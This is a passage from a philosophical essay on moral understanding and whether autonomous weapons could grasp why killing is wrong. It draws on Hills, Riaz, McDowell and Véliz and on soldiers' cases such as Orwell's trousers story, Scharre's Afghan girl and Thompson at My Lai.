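2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude, from the fact that the animals suffer, that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case, such as eggs from caged hens;
5. give the animals' suffering as the reason, if someone told her only that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case, if someone told her only the verdict.

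The qualification "in the right circumstances" is needed because Eleanor doesn't lose her understanding whenever she is asleep or has a fever. Hills thinks a person could know why eating meat is wrong without these abilities, and concludes that understanding why is different from knowing why.

Hills also thinks that someone can understand why something is true without knowing why. In her example, a school receives a set of history textbooks that are nearly all wildly inaccurate, and by chance you get the only good one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was an evil person. Hills says that you understand why he was evil but don't know why, because you could easily have got one of the inaccurate books.

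Riaz, who believes that understanding why is simply knowing why, compares this example to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. You seem to both know and understand why Stalin was evil if we focus on the good book, and to do neither if we focus on the bad ones. She thinks Hills gets a case of understanding without knowledge only by switching from one view of the example to the other halfway through.

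Riaz also asked relatives and friends who speak Urdu about a variant in which your book's author got the facts right by chance. They all found the idea of understanding without knowledge senseless. She adds that the Urdu word *samajh* can translate both "understanding why" and "knowledge why". The responses of a few relatives and friends are weak evidence, and having one word for both may make it harder to notice a difference between them.

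Her argument about degrees of understanding is better. Grimm knows that his gauges are dead because of the switch, while the mechanic also knows why a bad switch has that effect. Riaz holds that they differ only in that extra knowledge. If P is the fact to be explained, someone at the first degree knows that P is so because of Q. Someone at the second degree also knows why Q explains P, and there can be further degrees.

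She gives a moral example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma publicly jokes about how dull the talkative Miss Bates is. Mr Knightley tells Emma that it was badly done and explains why. Miss Bates is poor, she has come down in the world and will probably sink further, and other people will follow Emma's example. He says he would let the joke pass if Miss Bates were rich, so he can answer one of Woodward's questions about what would be different if the facts were different. Riaz says that Knightley understands why Emma acted wrongly because he knows the facts that made her action wrong. Someone who knew even more, including why small differences between cases change the verdict, could be expected to have all six of Hills's abilities. Riaz argues that Hills cannot just assume that a person might know all this and still not understand.

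Riaz also thinks that the list demands too much. She imagines Sara, who has little education but long experience of listening to people and seeing how her advice works out. Sara's judgement is good, but often she can give only the barest reasons for it. Riaz calls people like her "silent experts". Evelyn Harrison, an authority on Greek sculpture, was a real example. When the Getty Museum told her that it was about to buy a statue, she said she was sorry to hear it, but she couldn't say what was wrong with the statue. Moral experts can presumably also make good judgements that they can't explain.

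Sliwa similarly argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception is too narrow to account for the importance of first-personal experience. For example, a woman whose classmates used to laugh at her might know that Emma's joke was wrong before she could say why. *Idealization in moral understanding* notes that on Sliwa's account even a gut feeling of wrongness can count as moral understanding.

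Hills might say that Sara could explain her advice given time and a patient listener, or that she understands less than someone who can explain. But on Riaz's reading of Hills, someone who completely lacks one of the six abilities doesn't understand at all, which seems too harsh on Sara. Explaining is one of several signs of understanding, and a person who has given good advice in new situations for thirty years has shown a great deal of understanding without it.

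### Testing a machine at the checkpoint

Suppose one machine at the checkpoint stores ten thousand descriptions of scenes, each with the correct verdict, "may fire" or "hold fire". A second machine has one rule that it must hold fire if a man is surrendering, and another that a man who holds his rifle by the barrel is surrendering. Both machines hold fire when the man in the original case approaches. The first can give no reason, while the second can print "because he is surrendering", which is the right reason, but a programmer wrote that sentence and decided when it should appear.

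Two variations would show how far each machine's abilities go:

- **The wounded man.** An enemy soldier lies beside the road, too badly hurt to move, with his rifle out of reach. He has given no sign of surrender.
- **The club.** An enemy soldier who has run out of ammunition charges at a sentry. He is holding his rifle by the barrel so that he can use it as a club.

Someone who understands why surrender protects a man should be able to work out both variations. A man who surrenders has stopped fighting and put himself in his enemy's power. In the first variation, the soldier at the checkpoint must hold fire because the wounded man is also out of the fight, even though he hasn't surrendered. In the second, the soldier may fire because the man with the club is still in the fight, even though the grip is the same as in the original case.

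An examiner could describe the scenes to a machine in words, because noticing the morally important facts in an undescribed scene is another skill, which philosophers call moral perception. The table shows what the examiner might ask for and combines Hills's six abilities into four.

| Ability | The wounded man | The club |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | After hearing that he is safe because he can't fight, say whether it would matter if he reached a grenade | After hearing that he is still attacking, say whether it would matter if he dropped the rifle and knelt |
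| Explain in its own words | Say why he is protected, without using the word "surrender" | Say why the same grip no longer protects him |
| Go from the reason to the verdict | From "he can't fight", conclude "hold fire" | From "he is attacking the sentry", conclude "may fire" |
| Go from the verdict to the reason | From "hold fire", pick out his injury | From "may fire", pick out the attack and not the nationality of his uniform alone |

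The machine with stored verdicts will fail unless these scenes are in its memory. The machine with rules will have no rule that spares the wounded man, and it will spare the man with the club while he hits the sentry. If its programmer adds a rule for each scene, it will reach the right verdicts in them, but it may fail in another, such as one where an airman, whom the law also protects, parachutes from a burning plane. The programmer is much like the teacher who gives her student one more fact about the proof.

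An examiner therefore has to use cases that the designers didn't prepare for. A machine that starts with other people's verdicts might still come to have the abilities. Children start that way, and many go on to handle cases their parents never mentioned. If a machine could do everything in the table, and do the same for many unfamiliar scenes, it would have the abilities on Hills's list, however it acquired them.

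On Riaz's account, moral understanding requires knowledge, and knowledge involves belief, so a machine without beliefs would have no moral understanding, however good its answers were. If the machine with rules does have beliefs, it may know that firing would be wrong because the man is surrendering, which is understanding of the first degree. If it also knew that surrender matters because the man has stopped fighting, it would reach the second. A programmer can easily store that reason in the machine as a sentence, but storing the sentence isn't the same as knowing the reason. It is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the machine knows it without changing the case and watching what the machine does, so Riaz's examiner would probably ask many of the same questions as Hills's.

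The accounts have different practical consequences for a machine that resembles Sara. Suppose it gives the right verdict in both variations and in thousands of other unfamiliar scenes, but can't explain any of its verdicts. By Hills's standard it doesn't understand. Sliwa and Riaz could credit it with understanding if they accepted that it knows its verdicts are right. Riaz argues that Sara's understanding is the best explanation of her good record. With a machine, there is often another explanation, that the test scenes resemble its training scenes in some way the examiner hasn't noticed.

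Even if understanding doesn't require explanations, one reason to ask a machine for them is that they may reveal that it relied on the wrong feature, such as the colour of a jacket. But a machine trained on text might also produce a good explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict, a problem that also affects tests of language models. The examiner would have to change the supposed reason and check whether the verdict changes too.

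### Is a grasp more than the abilities?

An examiner can test a machine for the abilities Hills describes by asking it questions and judging its answers. The examiner doesn't have to decide whether the machine is conscious or what its internal states mean.

But some philosophers hold that grasping something takes more than having these abilities. Zagzebski says understanding is a state of "conscious transparency", so nobody can understand something without understanding that she understands it. If she is right, a machine without consciousness could do everything in the table and still not understand why it should spare the wounded man.

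Grimm objects that people can be wrong about whether they understand. You might find your refrigerator warm, notice that someone has unplugged it, and think you understand why it stopped working, when in fact it had a short circuit and someone then pulled out the plug for fear of fire. You may have exactly the same sense of understanding as someone who is right. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, goes further and argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

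The refrigerator example shows that a conscious sense of understanding isn't enough. It doesn't show that a person could understand without being conscious of anything, so Zagzebski's followers could accept it and still require consciousness in addition to true beliefs. Riaz thinks that grasping why something is so is just knowing why, and that no special mental state is needed. If Riaz is right, Sara could understand without being able to explain, and a silent machine that failed Hills's test might understand too, provided that it knew anything at all. If Zagzebski is right, a machine could pass the test without understanding anything. Adding more scenes to the test wouldn't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what else must be true of a machine that answers correctly for it to understand.

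## What does a soldier grasp that a description of the target leaves out?

An examiner who describes a scene has already decided which facts to mention, but a soldier watching a road has to pick them out himself. War memoirs contain several well-known cases of soldiers doing this. A longer log could include some of what they noticed, but the rest depends on how they understood the facts. The law forbade the shot at the invented checkpoint, whereas in most of the famous real cases the soldier could lawfully have fired.

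### The man holding up his trousers

George Orwell fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War. In *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943), he describes going out before dawn with another man to snipe at the Fascist trenches near Huesca. When Republican aeroplanes came over, a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He writes that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a ...". Orwell saw him as a fellow creature, and "you don't feel like shooting at him".

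A good sensor could have reported the man's missing clothes and occupied hands. It might also have reported that he was probably taking a message to an officer, as Orwell guessed, which would have made him a more useful target. The law permitted the shot, since the runner was an enemy soldier who had neither surrendered nor been hurt. Orwell held his fire because one rather comic fact, which the sensor could also have reported, changed how he thought of the man.

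Orwell does not make too much of this. He was a poor shot, the man was running a hundred yards away, and Orwell was mostly thinking about getting back to his own trench while the enemy watched the sky. He says he held fire only "partly" because of the trousers, and that the incident doesn't show very much, because such things happen all the time in wars.

In *Noncombatant Immunity and Military Necessity*, a chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) grouped Orwell's story with four others about what he called "naked soldiers".

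| Who tells the story | What he saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfred Owen, First World War | A lone German running towards the British, head down and arms stretched out in front of him | Nobody fired because he looked too funny, and the British soon took him prisoner |
| Robert Graves, First World War | A German taking a bath about 700 yards away | Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man |
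| Emilio Lussu, First World War | An Austrian officer lighting a cigarette | Lussu and his corporal both refused to fire |
| Raleigh Trevelyan, Second World War | A German wandering across the line of fire on a spring morning | Trevelyan told a comrade to scare him away |

The sergeant who took Graves's rifle saw the same man bathing that Graves did, and he fired. Today's drone operators often have a much closer view than either of them had. The Past's *War Classics*, a review of Walzer's book, asks what operators in Ukraine feel when they see a soldier's final moment of terror. Whatever they feel, a clear view of a frightened man evidently doesn't stop everyone who has it from killing him.

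Lussu thought about his decision longer than the others. He believed the war was justified and he had a duty to fire. But he felt that picking out and shooting one man who had no idea he was in danger would be murder, quite different from leading a hundred men against another hundred. Walzer reasonably points out that this kind of shooting is what snipers do.

Walzer himself thinks that all five shots would have been morally permissible as well as legal. Soldiers train to fight, carry weapons and fight on command. By becoming soldiers, even as conscripts, they have let others make them into dangerous men, so they remain legitimate targets even while they bathe or smoke. Someone who spares them acts out of kindness and does "less than is permitted". Sparing an enemy can also harm the soldier's own side. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where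 the British trenches were.

If Walzer is right, a gun that shot the bathing man would break no law and do him no wrong. But Graves saw, however dimly, that the man was no threat at that moment and was doing what anyone might do, and that this counts against killing him even if it doesn't settle the matter. The gun would not have recognized this. So these cases are good evidence that a fact can have moral significance that a target profile doesn't capture, but they give little evidence that a machine unable to grasp that significance would act wrongly.

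They also don't show that the insight can't be written down as a rule. Francis Lieber tried to write one when he drafted a code of conduct for the Union Army in the American Civil War. The code told soldiers not to fire on outposts and sentries except to drive them in. One could imagine extending this until armies could attack only soldiers who were actually fighting. Walzer says that such rules never lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side refuses to accept them. So the rules failed because they gave one side a military advantage, not because they were hard to word.

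### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Army of None*, he recalls lying behind rocks on the Afghan border with his sniper team in 2004. A farmer had spotted them. A girl of about five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, often glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and assumed she was whistling to the goats. Later they realised she had been carrying a radio and reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

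The soldiers talked afterwards about what they would do if it happened again. In a 2018 talk about the book, Scharre said they considered catching such a person and searching for a radio, to find out whether they had a couple of hours or no time at all. Nobody suggested shooting her. Scharre believes that shooting her would have been legal, because the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was helping the enemy to fight, but that it would have been plainly wrong.

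His account of the law is roughly right but oversimplified. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a "direct part" in hostilities. Reporting a unit's position to people who are about to attack it is a standard example. A lawyer might still hesitate to apply this rule to a six-year-old whom adults had sent up the hill, and would certainly ask what the team knew at the time. The team didn't know about the radio.

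Suppose a sensor had detected the girl's radio, located the transmission and translated her words. Each of these facts would strengthen the legal case for shooting her, but shooting her would be just as wrong. A machine guided only by the law of war would therefore become more likely to make the wrong decision as it gathered more information.

Scharre asks whether a robot would know when killing is lawful but wrong. A designer could have the machine estimate ages and obey a simple rule against firing at children, which would have protected the girl. The rule would need an exception for armed attackers, because a boy of fourteen might come up the same path and start shooting at the team, and most people would accept that the soldiers may shoot back. A programmer could then add something for a girl of six who walks towards them holding a grenade that she seems to think is a toy, but the soldiers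 apparently didn't need a list like this to know what to do.

### The pilot at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed some 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, according to HistoryNet. No law of war permitted the killings. Larry Colburn, a helicopter gunner whom HistoryNet interviewed about that morning, was flying in a small scout helicopter with its pilot, Hugh Thompson, and the crew chief, Glenn Andreotta.

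Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Hugh Thompson* describes how Thompson worked out what was happening in the village. He flew over it several times and saw no sign of an enemy, since nobody shot at him, and with every pass he became surer that something was terribly wrong. When he realised that American troops were slaughtering civilians, he landed his helicopter in their way. His crew trained machine guns on the troops while he rescued a group of villagers from a bunker. He landed again after seeing movement in a ditch full of bodies, and Andreotta waded in and brought out a boy who was unhurt but covered in other people's blood. Thompson reported the massacre, and an order to cease fire followed.

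The men Thompson stopped were nearer to the villagers than he was and could see them better, so a lack of information can't explain why they acted differently from him. The case also doesn't show that the right decision was too subtle for a rule, because a gun programmed not to fire at unarmed people would have killed far fewer of them than those soldiers did.

But Thompson did more than a gun that merely refused to fire would have done. He was there to look for the enemy, and he concluded that he had to stop his own side. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that possibility into a scouting machine's instructions. He had to see that the purpose of his flight no longer mattered, and then decide that protecting strangers justified threatening his comrades.

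Many people who later knew all the facts didn't see it Thompson's way. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, fellow officers shunned him as a turncoat for years before he and his crew received the Soldier's Medal. Some soldiers at My Lai may have seen exactly what he saw but been too frightened to act. *2 AM Courage & My Lai*, a U.S. Naval Academy ethics course page, treats the episode as an example of Napoleon's "two o'clock in the morning" courage, the kind people need when something happens that they couldn't have prepared for. Thompson needed that courage as well as understanding, and we can't tell from his story how many of the others lacked only one of them.

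### Seeing one fact as the one that matters

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that philosophers paid too much attention to choices and too little to how people see things before they choose. In her best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a woman believes that her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law noisy and undignified. She always behaves well towards her, but she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy. She makes an effort to look again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as cheerful and spontaneous. Murdoch lets us suppose that the couple have emigrated or that the daughter-in-law has died, so the older woman has no new behaviour to observe and changes only how she sees what she already knew.

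On this view, the most important moral work may be finished before anyone makes a decision. Lussu had attacked the Austrian trenches many times and had come to think of them as the home of "mysterious and terrible beings". Then he watched the Austrians drink coffee. He had presumably always known that they were men with ordinary habits, but he had not taken it in until then. An observer who recorded only whether people fired would have noticed nothing until Lussu lowered his rifle, and in Murdoch's own example there would have been no outward change to notice.

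John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) gives a more systematic account. A kind person reliably acts kindly when a situation calls for it, and McDowell thinks this reliability comes from a sensitivity that resembles perception. Two people may know the same facts about a scene, but only one of them sees a particular fact as the reason to act. He adds that, for a truly virtuous person, this fact "silences" the considerations on the other side, which means that they stop counting as reasons in that situation instead of being outweighed. Scharre's team fits this description well, since the idea of shooting the girl never came up and they didn't weigh her life against their safety.

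McDowell also argues that nobody could write down what such a person knows. However carefully someone drafts a code of kindness, a case will eventually turn up in which she can see that applying it mechanically would be wrong. She can't be relying on the code to see this. She could add a clause, as the programmer did for the boy with the gun, but she would need the same ability to recognise when the new clause fails.

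McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the natural objection that she must be following a more complicated rule without realising it. A teacher trains a pupil to count by adding two, and the pupil does well until he reaches 1,000, when he continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil could misread that too. At some point people simply have to share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell says that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object to moral judgement for depending on it too.

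This seems a fair description of how decent people often decide, but it is much less helpful for judging whether they have decided well. A soldier can see an entire village as the enemy just as immediately as Orwell saw a fellow creature, and he too may never consider the alternatives. McDowell thinks that only someone with a good upbringing can reliably tell the two kinds of seeing apart. He may be right, but this gives no independent test to an officer who has to choose between two soldiers, or between a soldier and a machine.

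### A pattern that nobody has written down

McDowell's argument is probably a problem for anyone who wants to build an ethical machine that consults a list of rules. But people don't learn to recognise cruelty from a list. A child hears adults call perhaps a few dozen acts cruel, then applies the word to acts that nobody has mentioned, and other people mostly agree with her.

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that learning to recognise cruelty from examples would be a miracle if cruel acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. There must be a pattern in the examples, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. A machine can learn such a pattern without being given a rule. Programs recognise faces very well, for example, though no programmer could write out the rule for recognising a particular face. So a machine might acquire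 moral knowledge from examples even if nobody can write that knowledge down as rules.

This strong reply defeats any quick argument from "no finite set of rules" to "no machine". But McDowell's supporters answer that only someone who already cares about what cruelty damages may be able to see what cruel acts have in common. To anyone else, the examples would look like a jumble. A learner without that concern might find some other pattern that fits all the examples so far and then continue differently, as the pupil did after 1,000.

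The two identical programs trained on the labels "combatant" and "rifle" show how this could happen, since nothing in their photographs separated the two ideas. More varied photographs would have helped, but there is disagreement about whether enough variety would always solve the problem or whether a learner will miss some differences because it has no stake in them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to have the stronger argument in principle, since whatever people respond to when they recognise cruelty must show up somehow in what they see and hear. Even so, any particular machine may not have found the right pattern.

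Scharre wrote in 2018 that AI programs could identify objects in images but couldn't connect them into a larger picture. Programs that describe whole scenes in sentences have since become common, so that part of his argument is out of date. His question about the girl still matters, because a program could describe her perfectly yet treat her as a target.

### Where the law relies on interpretation

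Applying the law takes judgement, as does showing kindness beyond what the law requires. If the difficult cases all concerned such kindness, a weapon that obeyed the law precisely might be good enough. The 1977 protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who surrender, people already in the enemy's power, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

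The rule on surrender doesn't list the signs that count. Raising hands or dropping a weapon usually does, but people surrender in whatever way they can. A white flag strictly means a wish to talk, though soldiers often use it to give up. An attacker may lawfully shoot a retreating soldier, because running away is not surrender. An observer therefore has to work out what the person intends to convey, and allow for a trick, even though it is illegal to feign surrender to kill an enemy.

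The rule on wounded soldiers concerns how a wound has affected a man's ability to fight, and a sensor that detects blood or a motionless body might not show that. A soldier who keeps firing with a shattered leg is still a lawful target, while one with no visible injury may be unconscious from a blast. If a third man lies still and watches the medics with one hand under his coat, a camera could record all of that without showing whether he is reaching for a pistol or pressing on a wound.

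The hardest judgement is about harm to civilians. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge and expects four civilians to die. A computer might predict the deaths better than any officer could, and it could also predict how many hours losing the bridge would delay an enemy column. But there is no agreed number of hours that would justify four deaths, and whether a delay justifies them also depends on its purpose. Someone could program a fixed number of hours per death, but that person would then have made the moral judgement in advance, without knowing which bridge would be attacked or who would be killed.

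Commanders also disagree about how much danger their own troops should accept for the sake of civilians. Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some danger, because they are the ones putting the civilians at risk. He is suspicious of officers who say they had no choice. He observes that a plea of "military necessity" is usually a statement about probability and risk, since there are nearly always other ways to improve the odds.

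These problems are harder in some settings than in others. Scharre points out that the law of war requires certain results, such as not attacking civilians deliberately, but doesn't require a human to choose the target. His example is an uncrewed vessel hunting submarines. A large metal object deep under the sea is not a school or a hospital, so identifying it takes little interpretation, although it might be a friendly submarine. The same software would be useless on a crowded street, where identifying a target depends much more on what people are doing and why.

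### Understanding in the manuals

The US Army's 2019 manual on command and control, ADP 6-0, ranks understanding above data, information and knowledge. Data are unprocessed observations. Processing turns them into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. Understanding here means grasping the relationships within a situation well enough for a commander to decide and act.

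Scharre's account of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov can illustrate the ladder. In September 1983, satellites detected flashes of light, and a warning system converted these into reports that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The system gave the reports its highest level of confidence. Petrov knew that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar operators told him they saw nothing. He put the chance of a real attack at about even, then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, as the flashes were sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds.

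Petrov based his judgement on reasons that a programmer could have included, such as a check against ground radar or a warning that five missiles make no sense as a first strike. But a programmer would have had to think of them beforehand, whereas Petrov thought of them that night. He was also far from sure what was happening, so if understanding required him to know, he didn't understand.

The ladder is useful for reminding staff officers that having a lot of data on a screen doesn't mean they understand the situation. It is less satisfactory as an account of understanding, because its decisive step is "judgement", which it leaves unexplained. The understanding it describes is also mostly operational, so a commander could reach the top of the ladder and still see a surrendering man only as an easy shot, as a sniper might.

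The former British definition of an autonomous system gave "understanding" a more specific meaning. The system had to use its grasp of its commanders' intent and its view of its surroundings to take "appropriate action to bring about a desired state". The idea comes from the way armies give orders. A captain tells the soldier at the checkpoint to keep weapons out of the town, and leaves him to work out how. When the man with the reversed rifle arrives, a machine that had reduced the order to "stop armed men" might shoot him, but the soldier can achieve what the captain wanted by taking him prisoner and confiscating the rifle.

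Taddeo and Blanchard report that a House of Lords committee found Britain's definition of autonomous weapons differed from those of its allies, which mostly depended on whether a human intervenes. At the other extreme, Israel told the United Nations that nobody should regard these weapons as "deciding" anything, because people always make the decisions. By the end of 2023, the British government no longer had an official definition, so another Lords committee was urging it to adopt one.

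Even a machine that met the old British standard would not necessarily understand anything morally, because the intent it understood could be wicked. A soldier who perfectly understood an order to kill everyone in a village, and his commander's reasons for giving it, would be no better for carrying it out intelligently. Thompson's achievement was partly that he stopped treating the aims of the operation as what mattered.

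### How often soldiers get it wrong

Orwell and Thompson are famous examples because not every soldier behaves as they did. The most cited evidence on ordinary soldiers comes from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which the Surgeon General's office sent to Iraq in 2006. The team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, mainly in units that had seen a lot of combat, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time. The roboticist Ronald Arkin lists the findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* to support his argument that robots could behave better than human soldiers.

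| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report someone in their unit for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

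About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information.

These figures are troubling, but they have limits. They record what people were willing to write on a form, which may understate what they did. On the other hand, a person who "did not agree" that he would report a killing may have been undecided, and angry opinions about dignity and respect don't always lead to violence. The 10% figure measures only acts such as a kick or a smashed door, which are very different from an unlawful killing. Since the team concentrated on units with heavy combat at a violent stage of one war, the percentages can't be applied to soldiers in general. An older study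 of Vietnam veterans, which Arkin also cites, is even harder to interpret. It found that every man in heavy combat had "seen atrocities or committed or abetted" the killing of noncombatants, a category that would include both Thompson and the men he stopped.

The MHAT IV figures also combine different failings. The soldiers who didn't know how to respond may have lacked moral understanding, or may have faced a dilemma that would puzzle anyone. But those who wouldn't report a killing probably understood that it was wrong and kept quiet out of loyalty to their friends or fear of them. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels. An angry soldier still knows what a civilian is, but he may stop seeing why it should matter to him, which is roughly the loss Murdoch's account would predict.

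Some failures come from interpretation itself. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin mentions a theory that they suffered from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. The crew saw an attack despite a correct report, through the same ability to find meaning in scattered facts that led Petrov to rightly disbelieve a false one.

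### Which soldier should a machine be compared with?

Soldiers at their best show what there is to understand at a checkpoint. Many people can miss something that is there, just as a whole class can fail to prove a true theorem. Thompson saw that the villagers' helplessness mattered more than his mission, and he was right however few other pilots would have seen it.

A government deciding whether to use a weapon has more reason to ask what ordinary soldiers would do in the same situation. If nine soldiers in ten never mistreat anyone and the tenth sometimes does, a machine could improve on the whole unit's record just by never getting angry. The people it encountered would be better off, but this would not show that the machine understood why they should not be mistreated.

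*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that one can't directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's, because a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where. Some missiles, for instance, home in on the strongest radio signal and can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If one hits a television station, the missile has worked as it always does, and the fault lies with the crew that fired it there. The paper proposes comparing soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones. This is sensible, and the question about the best or the average soldier then applies to the crew, who must understand in advance what the weapon will fail to detect.

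Averages also hide how much the soldiers in a unit differ from one another. Suppose a company replaced its riflemen with a hundred guns that all ran the same program and behaved slightly better than the average man. On most days this might save lives. But if a flaw in the program made the guns mistake the people of some village for the enemy, all hundred would do so at once. At My Lai, three men in a helicopter resisted the killing because they saw the village differently from the soldiers carrying it out.

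## Does grasping moral significance require feeling or consciousness?

Orwell saw the man holding up his trousers as a fellow creature, and it probably helped that Orwell knew what it was like to be cold and frightened. Some philosophers think that nobody can grasp why killing matters without knowing what pain, fear or loss is like, and that only a being that feels can know this.

People who ask whether grasping moral significance requires consciousness usually mean phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience. A soldier who touches a hot gun barrel pulls his hand away, remembers not to do it again, and feels pain. A robot could do the first two without feeling pain. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) contrasts this feel with "access consciousness", which only requires that information be available for things like memory and reasoning. Sentience here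 means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

### Why feeling might be necessary

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, the philosopher Steve Torrance examined what he called the Organic view, which holds that computers are unlikely to be sentient however much information they can process, so they can't be full moral agents. On this view, they would lack a kind of reasoning that depends on empathy. Torrance thought people who build ethical machines should take the view seriously, though he didn't claim to have proved it.

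Himma's strict definition of a moral agent requires several abilities, including noticing which facts make a moral rule relevant. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of these abilities presuppose consciousness. His reason is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. That is a good reason not to punish an autonomous gun, but it doesn't show that the gun couldn't notice morally relevant facts, such as that a man is surrendering.

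Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, connects understanding to feeling. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that behaves like one but has no experiences. Suppose you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it moved because of your pain if it has never felt any. A robot might likewise offer to carry someone's heavy shopping without knowing how aching arms feel. She says that the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason to help.

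Her argument has roughly these premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand why it is a reason, which includes understanding what it means to inflict pain.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain.
4. Only a sentient being can feel pain.
5. Algorithms are not sentient.

It follows that algorithms are not moral agents. Véliz adds that Moor's "explicit" and "full" ethical agents are a single category, because only a sentient being could identify moral problems and respond well to them.

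The fourth premise is a definition, and the first is close to one. Véliz admits she can't prove the fifth, but says she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and that anyone who thinks algorithms feel should produce the evidence. The second is more debatable, though it seems reasonable if acting for a reason means more than reacting to it. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the weakest.

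### Does understanding pain require having felt it?

Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because she thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. But it is unclear how having stubbed a toe could qualify anyone to understand childbirth, let alone torture. In Semler's example, Mel has sometimes been sad and tells a friend with depression that she therefore understands what depression means. The friend can reasonably object. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus.

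Semler concedes that everyone in these examples has felt something. She also admits that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She challenges Véliz to say what a small amount of experience contributes that facts about pain could not.

A machine that cannot feel might lack a sense of how bad pain is. Someone who had never felt pain might know that people avoid it and still not appreciate why they scream. A machine could estimate a pain's severity from what people give up to escape it, and might learn that most patients would accept several injections to avoid one kidney stone. But it would depend on people's words and behaviour for everything it knew about how pain feels, much as Eleanor depended on her friend for the view that eating meat is wrong. This is a limitation, but it needn't stop the machine from explaining its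 verdicts or extending them to new cases, and Semler argues that none of the six abilities on Hills's list requires consciousness.

The third premise also fits some wrongs better than others. Shooting the man at the checkpoint would be wrong even if he died instantly and felt nothing. Someone who has never been in pain might still see why his surrender should protect him. Véliz could reply that the man's life matters only because he can enjoy it and dread losing it. Even so, the soldier would need to know that the man has feelings, which is different from having feelings himself.

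Véliz raises two further worries about machines that merely behave like moral agents. The first is that these machines will follow stand-ins for moral reasons, such as "don't make people cry", and go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. The second is that designers may escape blame if people blame the machine instead. The first problem could affect any badly trained system, whether or not it felt anything. The second is a good reason to assign blame carefully, but it is not evidence about what a machine understands.

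Her better argument may be about caring. She agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that people also need sentiments. When we imagine hurting someone, we flinch, and that helps stop us. Semler answers that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce an action. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. A machine might likewise "desire" that strangers be well off. That would explain how it could act without feeling, but many people would say it still doesn't care about the strangers.

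### People who know the rules but care less

People with psychopathy show little guilt, remorse or sympathy, though many are intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong. If they understand morality as well as anyone else, understanding it doesn't depend on normal concern for others.

Researchers have often tested this with a task first designed for children, which the philosopher Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame*. Children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is not fine even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against hitting as moral.

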